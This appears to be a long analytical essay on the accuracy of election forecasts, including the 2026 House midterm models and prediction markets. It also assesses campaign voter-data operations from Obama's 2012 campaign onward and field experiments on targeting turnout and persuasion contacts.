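CBS News estimated that Democrats would win 229 House seats, according to Open Magazine's *Democrats Projected To Win 229 House Seats* (2026). EconoTimes' *CBS Model Puts Democrats at 229 House Seats in 2026 Midterms* (2026) reported that the accompanying survey covered 2,355 adults from October 21 to 23 and that the possible outcomes reached into the 230s. CBS News and YouGov used MRP for their House estimates in 2018 and 2022, so this was probably an MRP forecast too. If so, the forecast that depended most on modelling types of voter had a larger error than Focaldata's or ElectIt's. Its age partly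 excuses the error, because it was more than a week older than Focaldata's and the Democrats' prospects were improving.

Focaldata combined about 30,000 interviews from its monthly surveys with public polls and fundamentals, then simulated the election 50,000 times. The forecast's 90 percent range was 225 to 251 seats, and the result fell at least 8 seats outside it. The company uses MRP in Britain, but its American forecast mixed several kinds of information, so we can't tell from it how well MRP alone would have done.

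ElectIt is an academic model that requires no survey of individual voters. *ElectIt* (Ebanks, Katz and King, 2026) describes three versions. The first uses every House result since 1946, incumbency, candidates' past performance and the usual midterm losses of the president's party, but no polls. The second adjusts the national trend using polls on which party people will support for the House, and the third adds polls of single states and districts. The third version forecast that the Democrats would win 54.1 percent of the national vote, and about 239 seats if that vote share proved correct. The forecast lead was about 8 points, and the lead in the vote count was about 14.

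The Cook Political Report, whose analysts rate each race by judgement, expected the Democrats to gain a net 10 to 20 seats, according to News From The States' *With 2 weeks until midterms, analysts say Dems still on track* (2026). Adding this gain to the 215 seats the Democrats won in 2024 gives the range in the table.

All four forecasts were too low. The most likely shared cause is the polls, whose likely-voter models seem to have overestimated how Republican the electorate would be. Rerunning the forecasting models with the true national vote, as Hanretty did for Survation, would show how much of the shortfall came from polling error. Ebanks and colleagues plan to evaluate their model once all the races are decided.

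Both versions of Lewis-Beck and Tien's midterm model, which is based on aggregates, came closer to the result than any forecast in the table. The Republicans had won 220 seats in 2024, so if every seat they lost went to a Democrat, the October 2025 version implied 243 Democratic seats and the February 2026 version 264. The October version was a year old by election day. These results deserve little weight, because the two versions are 21 seats apart and nobody could have known in advance which to trust.

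District-level forecasts can also work without modelling individual voters. *A District-Level Forecast of the 2026 U.S. House of Representatives Midterm Elections* (Enns, Farah and colleagues, 2026) uses each district's past vote, expert ratings, the ratio of campaign donations and whether the race was contested. It also includes national and state polls and a term for midterms. A hundred days before the election, the model gave the Democrats a 9-in-10 chance of winning the House. In tests on elections since 1996, using only information available at the time, it was 96 percent accurate.

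The model's 96 percent accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because most House districts are safe for one party. Picking the party that won each district in the 2020 presidential election would have been right 95 percent of the time in 2022, when only 23 of the 435 districts elected a member of the other party. The same rule would have done much worse in the 1990s, when far more people split their votes between parties, so the model's record is better than the comparison with 2022 suggests. Enns and colleagues also found that chance couldn't explain the model's accuracy in races that experts had called toss-ups.

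The Democrats won both the House and the Senate in 2026. *Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms* (Scott, 2026) reports that every forecaster in the political science journal's special issue that included this model had predicted a Democratic House, but most had expected the Republicans to keep the Senate narrowly.

### Probabilities and prediction markets

Other forecasters published the probability that the Democrats would win the House. G. Elliott Morris, who runs FiftyPlusOne, graded his own site's final forecast against its rivals. Morris gives these figures for control of the House:

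| Forecaster | Chance of a Democratic House | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 0.0003 |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 0.0016 |
| Polymarket (market) | 94.5% | 0.003 |
| Kalshi (market) | 94% | 0.004 |
| VoteHub | 89% | 0.012 |
| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | 0.026 |

The ranking follows the order of confidence, as it must when only one event is graded and the favourite wins. Had the Republicans kept the House, FiftyPlusOne would have scored 0.96 and come last, and Decision Desk HQ would have come first with 0.71. On the actual result, Focaldata's 99 percent would have scored 0.0001, better than every forecast in the table, although its seat forecast was 22 short. Morris acknowledges that very small differences in modelling could have put any of these forecasters first.

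FiftyPlusOne also beat the Kalshi market on control of both chambers on each of the 95 days from August 1. The site gave the Democrats a higher chance than the market did throughout, and the Democrats won both, so the 95 comparisons all depend on the same two results and are not independent evidence.

The *New York Times* did its own scoring, which is more useful because it covered individual races and the newspaper was not scoring its own forecasts. For most of the campaign, prediction markets did no better than forecasts based on polls and other indicators, according to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). Markets did better close to election day, as the polls became stale. Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, reports that his site had the best score over the whole cycle, although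 the markets beat it on individual races in the final days.

Traders can use any information, including the output of individual-level models, so the markets' performance doesn't show whether individual-level or aggregate forecasting is better. It does suggest that any private data traders had was of little use for most of the campaign.

### How many elections it takes to rank forecasters

There are too few elections to establish which of several good forecasters is best. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) make this argument about presidential elections in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) quotes their conclusion that "society simply lacks sufficient data to evaluate forecasts empirically."

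A small example shows the problem. Suppose favourites really win 80 percent of elections. Forecaster A always gives the favourite an 80 percent chance, and forecaster B always says 70 percent. When the favourite wins, A scores 0.04 and B scores 0.09, so A is ahead by 0.05. When the favourite loses, A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.49, so B is ahead by 0.15. On average,

A's advantage per election = 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.01

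A's advantage over B averages 0.01 and varies from one election to the next with a standard deviation of 0.08. The standard error of the average after *n* elections is 0.08/√*n*, so A's expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after 256 elections, which would take about a thousand years with one presidential election every four years. After five elections, B has the better score 26 percent of the time.

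Worse forecasters are easier to spot. Someone who gives every favourite a 50 percent chance would fall behind A by an average of 0.09 per election. By the same calculation, detecting that gap would still take about 29 elections, which is more than a century of presidential elections.

Counting each state or district separately helps only a little, because forecasts in the same year tend to miss in the same direction. In 2026, for example, most Senate polls underestimated the Democrat. As with errors about individual voters, even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit of a large sample. If the errors in 40 close races have an average correlation of 0.3, the races provide only about as much information as 3 independent ones.

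Forecasts of vote shares are more informative than forecasts of winners, because they distinguish a near miss from a large one. Hanretty's comparison also holds the national vote constant, which removes the largest shared error. But it covers only one election, an unusual one in which the governing party lost 20 points. Uniform swing might have done much better in a year when the governing party lost only 5.

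A single election can still show that a forecast was overconfident. Survation's model gave Labour a near-zero chance of winning fewer than 418 seats in the 2024 election, but Labour won 411, so the model must have understated its uncertainty. Focaldata's miss in 2026 is much weaker evidence of overconfidence, because one election in ten should fall outside a 90 percent range even when the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

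## What campaign data operations delivered

Unlike public forecasters, who publish before the vote, campaigns usually keep their forecasts secret until it is over, and then the people who made them decide what to release. Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign is unusually well documented because its staff later described their methods to journalists at length.

### Obama's 2012 forecasts

The campaign built its scores from large, brief telephone surveys of people on official lists of registered voters. In September and October, call centres completed 8,000 to 9,000 interviews a night, according to HuffPost's *How The Obama Campaign's Polls Got It Right*, and asked little beyond which candidate people preferred and how strongly. An earlier round had reached 54,739 voters in two weeks, according to Slate's *Victory Lab* (2012). Analysts used the survey answers to give every voter on file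 a support score and a turnout score.

Dan Wagner, who ran the 54-person analytics department, had already tried the approach for the Democratic Party in 2010. MIT Technology Review's *How Obama's Team Used Big Data to Rally Voters* (2012) reports that Wagner foresaw the party's surprise loss of a Massachusetts Senate seat, and that his forecasts for that year's congressional races missed by an average of 2.5 percent. He began making those forecasts in June, and without the dated originals, an outsider can't tell whether the 2.5 percent is for the June forecasts or later ones.

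The 2012 forecast mixed individual and aggregate data. Each night the analysts combined the survey calls with the campaign's conventional polls and public polls, corrected each source for its usual lean, and ran about 66,000 simulated elections. Each simulation added a plausible error to every state's estimate and determined the winners. A candidate's estimated chance of winning a state was the share of simulations in which they won it. HuffPost notes that the model had much in common with Nate Silver's and Simon Jackman's public models. Its accuracy is therefore poor evidence for the value of individual-level data alone.

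Jim Messina, Obama's campaign manager, wrote in an article quoted by Political Wire (2016) that he told Obama on the eve of the election to expect 332 electoral votes, which is the number Obama won. The campaign's last projection for the 11 battleground states was 51 percent to 48. With some ballots still uncounted, the result stood at 51.1 to 47.5.

That is very accurate, but a public forecast without a voter file did as well. Votamatic's *Evaluating the Forecasting Model* (2012) describes a model that used only state polls and historical data. It first predicted 332 electoral votes on June 23. On election day it had the right winner in all 50 states, with an average error of 1.7 points in the vote share. Even the polls added little that year, because the swing from 2008 was almost uniform across states. Solman's *They All Got it Right* (2012) adds that the prediction markets were also right,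 and that Ray Fair's economic model came well within its margin of error.

Messina also claimed errors of 0.2 points in Florida and 0.4 in Ohio, in remarks quoted by RedState's *Sometimes It Really Is Different This Time* (2012). He said the only state the models got wrong was Colorado, where Obama did a point better than expected. If the campaign's forecasts were that close in every battleground state, they were probably better than the public ones. But two good figures are weak evidence of that, because if the errors in 11 states had a standard deviation of 2 points, the two smallest would both be within 0.4 points more than half the time.

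The campaign's most detailed check came from early ballots in Hamilton County, Ohio. Before the polls opened on election day, officials released the names of 103,508 people who had already voted. Wagner's team found that 58,379 of them, or 56.4 percent, had support scores above 50.1. Obama received 56.6 percent of those ballots when the county counted them.

This was a good forecast of the total, but it doesn't show that the scores were right about individuals. If everyone above the line had a true 80 percent chance of backing Obama and everyone below it had a 20 percent chance, he would have received only 53.8 percent. The count shows only that the mistakes in the two directions differed by about 200. There could have been about a thousand in each direction, or about twenty thousand.

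Large samples were more useful for watching small areas. In October the campaign detected a drop of about 5 points in Obama's support around Green Bay, Wisconsin, where it was completing nearly 600 interviews every three days, compared with perhaps 100 for a typical tracking poll. The campaign aired a new advertisement there and asked Messina to send Obama and Bill Clinton. Romney still carried the county by 1.8 points.

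David Simas, the campaign's director of opinion research, said the sample was large enough to rule out noise, but that is too confident for a single pair of three-day samples. With 600 interviews in each, a drop of 5 points occurs by chance about 4 percent of the time, so two or three of the 66 media markets that reached battleground states would show one in each comparison. Simas's conclusion is more plausible if the drop persisted, and the campaign also had tens of thousands of other contacts with voters as evidence. It is unknown whether the response won any votes, because the campaign had no similar market where it did not respond.

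### Volunteers and television

The campaign used the scores to decide which doors volunteers knocked on and which numbers they called. A third score, from 0 to 10, estimated how easily a volunteer could win a person over. To build it, the campaign had volunteers attempt 500,000 conversations in February 2012, then polled a random selection of voters to see whose support had shifted.

*Data You Can Believe In* (Rutenberg, 2013) reports that by March the analysts had a list of roughly 15 million persuadable voters in the swing states. Larry Grisolano, who oversaw the advertising budget, told Rutenberg that the campaign knew the name of every wavering voter it needed. Nobody can check this claim, because no official record shows who wavered.

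The list also guided television spending, which took about half the budget, or more than $400 million. A research firm called Rentrak matched the list to cable companies' billing files and returned the voters' viewing histories without their names. In Denver, its data covered 100,000 people, about 20,000 of them on Obama's list, while the ratings company Nielsen had a sample of 600. Software called the Optimizer then divided the day into 96 quarter-hours and searched 60 channels for the slots with the most persuadable viewers per dollar. Its best buys included 1 a.m. repeats of the entertainment show *The Insider*.

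The savings figures are easier to trust than most claims about the campaign because outside firms measured them. National Media, a Republican ad-buying firm, found that Obama paid about 35 percent less than Romney per broadcast commercial. The monitoring firm Kantar Media CMAG found that Obama and his supporting super PAC aired nearly 40,000 more spots than Romney's side while spending about $90 million less.

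However, the campaign saved nothing if the cheaper slots also reached 35 percent fewer persuadable viewers. Obama's buyers also booked early, which lowers prices without any data on voters. Federal law entitles candidates, but not outside groups, to a station's lowest rates near an election, so a side that relies heavily on outside groups pays more for the same airtime. Carol Davidsen, who oversaw the Optimizer's development, told Rutenberg that prices would have risen if Romney had pursued the same viewers, so part of the advantage depended on the opponent not having the same tool.

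### Where scores save money

*Political Campaigns and Big Data* argues that campaigns should judge every activity by the votes it produces and what it costs. Before scores for individual voters became common, campaigns chose whom to contact by party registration, how their precinct had voted, and simple rules such as whether they had voted in three of the last four general elections. Scores save money when they help campaigns choose people better than those methods did.

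A calculation shows how much this depends on the rule. Enos and Fowler's *Aggregate Effects of Large-Scale Campaigns on Voter Turnout* cites estimates that an attempted phone call raises turnout by 0.4 percentage points on average and costs about 30 cents. So 10,000 calls cost about $3,000 and bring out about 40 extra voters, some of whom will vote for the opponent. The levels of support below are invented.

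| People called | Share who support the candidate | Extra votes for and against | Net gain | Cost per net vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in a friendly precinct | 60% | 24 and 16 | 8 | $375 |
| People with high support scores | 80% | 32 and 8 | 24 | $125 |
| Registered members of the party | 90% | 36 and 4 | 32 | $94 |

The scores cut the cost by two thirds compared with calling a whole precinct. Where the state records party registration, though, the campaign should call registered party members first and use the scores only once it has called them all. The saving is greatest in states where public records contain the least information about party, but the scores are also based on less information there.

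Nickerson and Rogers think the extra efficiency from scores can decide a close contest, but they don't claim that scores transformed campaigning the way television did in the 1960s. When The Intercept (2015) asked Nickerson whether anyone could quantify the value that big data added, he said no.

### Romney's polls and Orca

Romney's data science team was less than a tenth the size of Obama's analytics department, and his campaign trusted conventional polls that were badly wrong in several states. *The Internal Polls That Made Mitt Romney Think He'd Win*, in The New Republic, gives the final polling figures for six states, supplied by a Romney aide. The polls had Romney ahead by 3.5 points in New Hampshire, which he lost by 5.6, and by 2.5 in Colorado, which he lost by 5.4. They had Iowa tied, and he lost it by almost 6. The figures for Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and Minnesota were much closer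 to the results.

Romney's pollster, Neil Newhouse, asked people how likely they were to vote on a 10-point scale and, according to MIT Technology Review, disregarded anyone who answered seven or below. The electorate was younger and less white than the campaign expected. This fits the evidence that people predict their own turnout badly, but it can't fully explain the campaign's polling errors. New Hampshire and Iowa are overwhelmingly white, and the public polls, many of which also relied on respondents' own answers, were accurate enough for Votamatic to call every state correctly.

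The campaign also had an election-day system called Orca. Volunteers at polling places were supposed to report who had voted, so that the campaign could contact supporters who had not. The system broke down on the day, and Babelniche's *Big Data Comes to Politics* (2013), a blog post, calls it a "total fiasco". Orca shows the risk of untested software more than any weakness in voter modelling, since volunteers can't use a list they can't open, however accurate it is.

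### Turnout on either side of a state line

If Obama's better data had mobilised many more supporters, the effect should be visible in turnout. Enos and Fowler looked for the effect of the 2012 campaigns by comparing people in the same television market but different states. In the Denver market, for example, people in Colorado and Wyoming saw the same advertisements and local news. Both campaigns worked hard for Colorado's electoral votes and ignored Wyoming, so volunteers and callers contacted people in Colorado but hardly anyone in Wyoming.

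One study used turnout records for almost every eligible voter in the country. It measured campaign effort by the calls, mail and visits that Romney's campaign had attempted in each state, weighted by the cost of each type of contact. Effort was highest in Nevada, at about $3.40 per eligible voter. Going from no effort to Nevada's level raised turnout by 7 to 8 percentage points. Across all states, campaigning brought out an estimated 2.6 million people who would not otherwise have voted.

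Residents on the two sides of the state lines seem to have been alike before the campaign, with similar turnout in 2010 and about equal interest in politics in surveys from early 2012. The effect was also larger among people whom the campaigns were more likely to target. It was about 11 points in the groups that looked most Republican or most Democratic, and 6 or 7 points among those in the middle. Living in a swing state could still motivate some people to vote without any contact from a campaign, but Enos and Fowler consider that effect small.

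The comparison doesn't isolate the value of data, because other parts of the ground campaign also change at the state line. Colorado had more callers, volunteers and mail, as well as more use of scores. The estimate also combines the work of both candidates and outside groups.

Enos and Fowler estimate that voters in the most contested states each received 7 to 10 calls, 1 or 2 pieces of mail and 1 or 2 visits. If contacts simply add up, then at the top of those ranges

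10 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.7 + 2 × 1.0 = 7.4 points

which is the whole effect, with nothing left for better targeting to explain. But at the bottom of the ranges the same sum gives only 4.5 points, so it can't rule out a contribution from data. Data may also have helped campaigns reach this scale in the first place. The turnout gap between the most competitive states and the rest was under 6 points in every presidential election from 1980 to 2004, then rose to 9.1 in 2008 and was 6.9 in 2012. Enos and Fowler attribute the rise mainly to the growth of ground campaigning, which cheaper individual-level data made easier.

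Obama's and Romney's campaigns had similar effects on the turnout of their apparent supporters despite the difference in analytics, which is harder to reconcile with accounts that credit Obama's data. Enos and Fowler note that Democrats may be harder to mobilise, in which case better data could have offset that disadvantage. They had to guess who supported whom from race, gender and income, and they did not measure persuasion.

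### The same errors in 2016

Hillary Clinton hired many of Obama's veterans and relied heavily on their methods. Cook reports in *How Analytical Models Failed Clinton* that the campaign trusted its models so much that it stopped tracking polls in several states during the last month. The campaign and its allies advertised little in Michigan and Wisconsin until the end, and Clinton narrowly lost both.

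Cook's own figures cast doubt on his claim that tracking polls would certainly have caught the decline. Clinton led in all 32 public polls of Wisconsin from mid-August, and by 6 points in the final poll from the state's most respected pollster. She led by 3.6 points in Michigan's final public polling average. The campaign's own polls could have been wrong in the same way. Outsiders cannot check what its models showed either, because little is public about Ada, the algorithm that informed its strategy. Roff, Winterton and Bliss could only infer that it used standard inputs such as demographics and past voting.

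The Republican models also underestimated Donald Trump. Staff at the Republican National Committee expected him to win 240 electoral votes, according to a Yahoo News report quoted by Political Wire (2016). Even the most optimistic models from Cambridge Analytica, a firm known for targeting voters by personality, predicted he would lose. MIT Technology Review's *Prediction Models Gone Wild* (2016) reports that Trump's own data team gave him a one-in-five chance of winning.

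A plain average of public polls did better than the committee. AAPOR's *2016 Election Polling Report* (2023) quotes a passage in which the final averages in each state implied 266 electoral votes for Trump, who won states worth 306. The committee's state estimates were mixed. On the Friday before the election, they put Trump ahead by 0.2 points in Michigan, which was exactly right, and by 2.4 in Ohio, which he won by about 8. They put him behind by 2.8 in Florida, which he won by about 1.

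In 2016, the company VoteCastr tested the campaigns' approach in public. It combined microtargeting models with early-voting data and observations of election-day turnout, and published its estimates through *Slate* while people were still voting. SFist (2016) reports that its final tallies had the wrong winner in five of seven swing states. A running total for Wisconsin, given in RTInsights' *Real-Time Election Predictions* (2016), had Clinton ahead by 995,000 votes to 856,000, a lead of 7.5 points in a state she lost by 0.8. Since VoteCastr was observing turnout on the day, much of the error probably came from its estimates of whom people supported, which depended on surveys, as a campaign's do.

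### Campaigns since 2016

Less is public about later operations. Polls underestimated Trump again in 2020, and solomonmg (2020) found in *Past vote data outperformed the polls. How did it go so wrong?* that projecting each state's past vote predicted the battleground states better than the polls did. A campaign that fitted support scores to its own survey calls that year risked repeating the pollsters' error for every voter on its list, because people who avoid pollsters may also avoid a campaign's callers.

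After Kamala Harris lost in 2024, her adviser David Plouffe said that the campaign's internal polls had never shown the leads that some public polls gave her. This is only weak evidence in favour of private data, because Plouffe said it after the result was known and was talking about polls, not voter scores. Pollsters and public forecasters have begun to explain their misses in the 2026 midterms, but neither party seems to have released internal forecasts that could be checked against the results.

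### Credit after the result

Campaign data gets much of its reputation from elections that its users won. Three months after Obama's re-election, OR/MS Today's *Analytics* (2013) reported that leading practitioners in both parties thought he had won in significant part because his analytics were better. By then some of his staff were selling the method. Grisolano and several colleagues had founded a company that pitched it to the casino chain Caesars, and Wagner was about to announce his own firm, backed by Google's chairman. They had a financial reason to emphasise the successes, though that doesn't make their accounts false. However, according to Pacific Standard's *Obama's Not-So-Big Data*, Obama's own analysts readily said that data had not won the election.

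The Republicans did the same in 2016. *Republican Party leaders take victory lap* (The Hill, 2016) describes a press conference, held within a week of Trump's victory, at which party officials credited their data and ground operation. That operation had forecast that he would lose. Forecasting and targeting are different tasks, so the party could have been wrong about the result and still have chosen the right voters to contact, but the victory doesn't show that it did.

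Rivals also copy each other, which makes the effect of data harder to measure. The Republican committee said it had built its turnout operation by studying Obama's campaigns, according to KBIA (2016). If each party's data adds a point to its own vote, the gains cancel out and data appears to have had no effect, even though either party would have done worse without it. Election results show only the difference between the two operations, mixed with differences in candidates, money and the economy.

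Losing campaigns have little reason to publish their models, and winning ones can choose which figures to mention. Messina trusted the approach until the 2016 result. In the article about his 332 electoral votes, published five days before that election, he wrote that only campaigns able to target individual voters could truly assess a race, and that Clinton's was one of them.

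## Field experiments on choosing whom to contact

A randomised experiment can isolate the effect of a single kind of contact, whereas an election result reflects the combined effects of a campaign's data, candidate and budget.

### Likely supporters and responsive voters

Campaigns usually choose whom to contact by what people are likely to do anyway, such as support the candidate. An uplift model ranks people by how much contact would change what they do, which can produce a different order. Suppose that 90 percent of one group supports the candidate, nearly everyone in the group already votes, and a phone call raises turnout by 1 point. In another group, only 70 percent support the candidate, but a call raises turnout by 5 points. A thousand calls to the first group bring out 10 more voters, 9 of them supporters, for a net gain of 8 votes. A thousand calls to the second bring out 50 more,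 35 of them supporters, for a net gain of 20.

To train an uplift model, an analyst fits one model of turnout to the people a campaign contacted in a randomised experiment and another to the people it did not contact. Both models then estimate the chance of voting for everyone on the campaign's list, and the difference between the two estimates is the predicted uplift. If the first model gives someone a 58 percent chance of voting and the second gives 52 percent, the predicted uplift is 6 percentage points. The campaign contacts people in order of predicted uplift per dollar, starting with the highest, until the money runs out.

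Analysts can check predicted uplift for a group, though not for one person, by setting aside part of the experiment before fitting the models. Among the people set aside, they look at those the models would select for contact. The experiment randomly assigned some of these people to be contacted and others not, so comparing the turnout of the two groups gives a fair estimate of how much contact raises turnout among the people selected. Without this check, analysts can easily mistake chance differences between subgroups for real ones. An analyst who tests 20 subgroups at the usual 5 percent significance level can expect one of them to stand out even if they all respond alike.

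Standard modelling methods also tend to choose the wrong variables for deciding whom to contact. Imai and Strauss (2010), in *Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects from Randomized Experiments*, distinguish *predictive* variables, which help forecast whether someone will vote, from *prescriptive* ones, which help decide whether to contact them. Past turnout is a strong predictor, but if a phone call adds 1 percentage point to everyone's chance of voting, past turnout doesn't help choose whom to call. Imai and Strauss therefore rank variables by how much extra turnout a contact plan could gain from using them.

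### Gains from uplift models in three experiments

Imai and Strauss tested their method on three existing experiments. In the first, about 8,000 newly registered people had given their mobile numbers to two non-partisan organisations, which texted a random half of them the day before the 2006 midterms. The text raised turnout by 3.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.1. If the organisations could afford to text only 10 percent of the list, choosing recipients with the model would have raised overall turnout by more than three times as much as choosing them at random.

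That implies an effect of more than 9 points on each person the model picked. But a tenth of the list is only about 800 people, and comparing 400 of them with the other 400 gives a margin of error of about 7 points, so the true advantage could be much smaller. The model also helped only when the budget was too small to text everybody, because it did not identify anyone whom the texts discouraged.

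The second experiment, in Michigan's August 2006 primary, included more than 300,000 people and compared several mailings. The most effective one showed people their own voting record and their neighbours', and it raised turnout from 30 to 38 percent. When Imai and Strauss let the model choose a mailing for each person, it chose that one for everybody, and age, sex and voting history added nothing. The experiment was still very valuable, because it showed which mailing worked best. (They trained the model on only 20,000 of the participants, so it could have missed small differences between voters.)

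In the third experiment, which tested persuasion, a liberal group canvassed in September 2006 for two Democratic candidates for the Pennsylvania State House. Its visits seem to have helped the Republicans, so Imai and Strauss worked out the best contact list for the Republicans. Contacting the most responsive 10 percent of voters raised the Republicans' chance of winning about as much as contacting a random 70 percent.

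This is the largest gain of the three, but a campaign could hardly reproduce it. The model used survey answers about party identification, abortion, political interest and Senate vote, which no campaign has for everyone on its list. The survey also took place after the canvassing, which could have changed some of the answers.

### Who responds to turnout campaigns

Enos and Fowler cite estimates that a call, a piece of mail or a visit raises turnout by an average of 1 percentage point or less. These estimates come from an analysis by Green, McGrath and Aronow that pooled more than 200 experiments.

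Efforts to raise turnout have the most effect on people in the middle of the turnout range. According to adambrown.info's notes on *Who is Mobilized to Vote*, Arceneaux and Nickerson reanalysed 11 field experiments in 2009 and found the strongest effects among people who were indifferent about turning out. In *Unresponsive and Unpersuaded*, Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers (2016) summarise a 2014 analysis by Ryan Enos and colleagues, in which mail, calls and visits had small effects on people with a low chance of voting, large effects on those with a middling to high chance, and smaller effects on near-certain voters.

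A logistic turnout model predicts roughly this pattern. If a visit adds 0.2 to everyone's total *s*, it raises a 50 percent chance of voting to 55 percent, but a 90 percent chance only to about 92 percent and a 10 percent chance only to about 12 percent. An ordinary turnout score therefore partly indicates whom a visit would affect most, and campaigns that concentrate on people with middling scores are using a crude uplift model without running an experiment. Imai and Strauss compared their method with contacting people at random, which is a weaker baseline than the one campaigns use.

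### Two million people in 2020

Phone calls and leaflets expose voters to less campaigning than a whole campaign does. In 2020 the left-leaning non-profit Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. It targeted people with middling scores for both Trump support and turnout, and kept a random group off its target list. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) compared 1.7 million people in the target audience with nearly 290,000 in the control group. The advertisements appeared an average of 754 times per targeted person.

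The campaign changed turnout by −0.06 points on average, with a standard error of 0.12. Behind that average were two small effects in opposite directions:

| Trump support score | Effect on turnout | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40 (Biden leaners) | +0.4 points | 0.2 |
| 60 to 70 (Trump leaners) | −0.3 points | 0.3 |

The difference of 0.7 points would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time if the two groups responded alike. It was larger for early voting, at 1.0 points, but Aggarwal and colleagues had not planned that comparison and call it exploratory.

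A support score therefore helped predict how people would respond, but it would not have improved Acronym's list much. Bringing out Biden leaners and keeping Trump leaners at home both help Biden, so dropping either group would have reduced his gain. Acronym would have needed to sort people by predicted response only if its goal had been to raise overall turnout.

The advertising was also expensive for the effect it had. *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* gives the cost as $4.46 per targeted voter. Even if Acronym had advertised only to Biden leaners at that price, each extra voter would have cost about $1,100. By comparison, a 30-cent phone call that raises turnout by 0.4 points costs $75 per extra voter. The comparison is a little unfair to Acronym, because its advertisements were meant to change people's minds, and the experiment did not measure whom anyone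 voted for.

Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the experiment in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'* and reproduced the original results. They then applied a *causal forest*, a random forest whose trees separate people by how strongly they respond, and found larger effects, including a statistically significant one on average turnout. They attribute the discrepancy to the method and don't think it undermines the original findings. But estimating an average effect in a randomised experiment doesn't require a forest, so the simpler estimate near zero seems safer.

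Digital advertising also had no detectable effect on voter registration in three randomised trials reported in *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023). The trials targeted groups with low registration, and the advertisements reached many people and drew relatively high engagement.

### Persuasion close to a general election

Persuading a voter can be worth twice as much as mobilising one, because it takes a vote from the opponent as well as adding one, but it is much harder. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 existing studies with nine of their own, run with the canvassing organisation Working America. The existing studies suggest that campaign contact in the last two months before a general election persuades about 1 voter in 800. The most optimistic figure Kalla and Broockman consider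 defensible is 1 in 175.

Their own studies greatly increased the evidence on conversations with voters, which researchers expected to be the most persuasive kind of contact. With these studies included, the average effect of personal contact was 0.58 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.50 to 1.66. Poor canvassing doesn't explain the weak result, because the same organisation moved support by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor.

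Kalla and Broockman think the effect of contacting voters depends on whether the ballot has party labels. By the end of a general election, most voters have heard the arguments and settled on the party they usually prefer. On ballot measures, which have no party labels, contact moved votes by an average of 3.2 points. In primaries the average was 4.5 points, but the confidence interval included zero.

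This near-zero average is for people whom real campaigns had chosen to contact, often with the help of scores, so it is direct evidence that the usual methods find few persuadable voters. It doesn't show how much the scores contributed, because the experiments compared contact with no contact, and a random list might have done even worse. Druckman (2023), in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, notes that there is surprisingly little research on whether targeting makes persuasion work. Most of the experiments also measured the effect of one additional contact, and many effects too small to detect could still add up over a whole campaign.

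Contact much earlier in a campaign often does change minds, but the change doesn't last. Kalla and Broockman found four studies that measured the same people more than once. These are the effects in approximate percentage points:

| Contact | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Contact close to the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
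| Television, Rick Perry's campaign for governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race, 2016 | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature, 2015 | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not measured |

All the effects in the first column are statistically significant, and none of the others is.

This is a serious problem for uplift models of persuasion. A campaign has to run its experiment early enough to use the results, but people who respond to an early experiment may not respond in October. For example, the February conversations behind Barack Obama's 2012 persuasion score may have changed people's minds at the time without revealing who could still be persuaded in the autumn.

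### Exceptions to the near-zero average

Kalla and Broockman describe three cases in which persuasion seems to have worked close to a general election. All three involved an unusual candidate and an expensive search for persuadable voters.

In Oregon in 2008, a pro-choice organisation surveyed voters and sent mail only to those who said they were pro-choice. Many of them didn't know that the Republican senator disagreed with them. The mail raised support for the Democrat by 3.9 points. Detail about individuals mattered here, but it came from each voter's own survey answer. Most people don't answer surveys, so a campaign can't draw up many lists this way.

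The second case comes from North Carolina in 2016, where Working America's canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law governing which bathrooms transgender people could use. An experiment showed that Black voters responded well to the flyers and white voters badly. The organisation had not expected this, and it removed many white voters from its list. Unlike most states' voter files, North Carolina's records race.

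In Ohio, Working America also used an experiment to choose better targets for its conversations about the presidential race. The later canvassing moved support by an estimated 2.75 points. This estimate is weaker evidence than an experimental result because it compares changes in opinion between people canvassers reached and people they didn't, and other differences between the two groups could have affected those changes.

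Kalla and Broockman are more enthusiastic in their brief for campaigns, *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*. They write that experiment-based targeting produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 more in another state's Senate race. The first figure fits the Ohio estimate if each converted voter counts twice, once for each candidate's total. The second is hard to reconcile with the article's estimate for the North Carolina Senate race, which is 2.5 points with an interval from −3.4 to 8.4. Across both states and both races, the average was about 0.9 points and not distinguishable from zero. According to the article, the exceptions could be statistical flukes.

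### A persuasion effort that backfired

A model can also select people whom contact will make less likely to support the campaign's candidate. In October 2008 a liberal organisation used a vote model to select 56,000 people in Wisconsin as persuadable Obama voters, with support scores averaging 48 out of 100. It randomly assigned them to visits, calls, mail, some combination of these or no contact. Canvassers asked a few questions and, unless the person strongly supported either candidate, delivered a ten-sentence message about the economy.

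Bailey and colleagues estimate that the visits reduced support for Obama by about 1.9 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 2.9. Among people who had voted in at most two of the previous nine elections, the estimated loss was 3.7 points. The size of the loss is uncertain because only 12,442 people gave a preference in the follow-up survey, and the researchers had to estimate the preferences of the rest. Some of their other methods gave results that chance could explain, but a meaningful gain for Obama is very unlikely under any of them.

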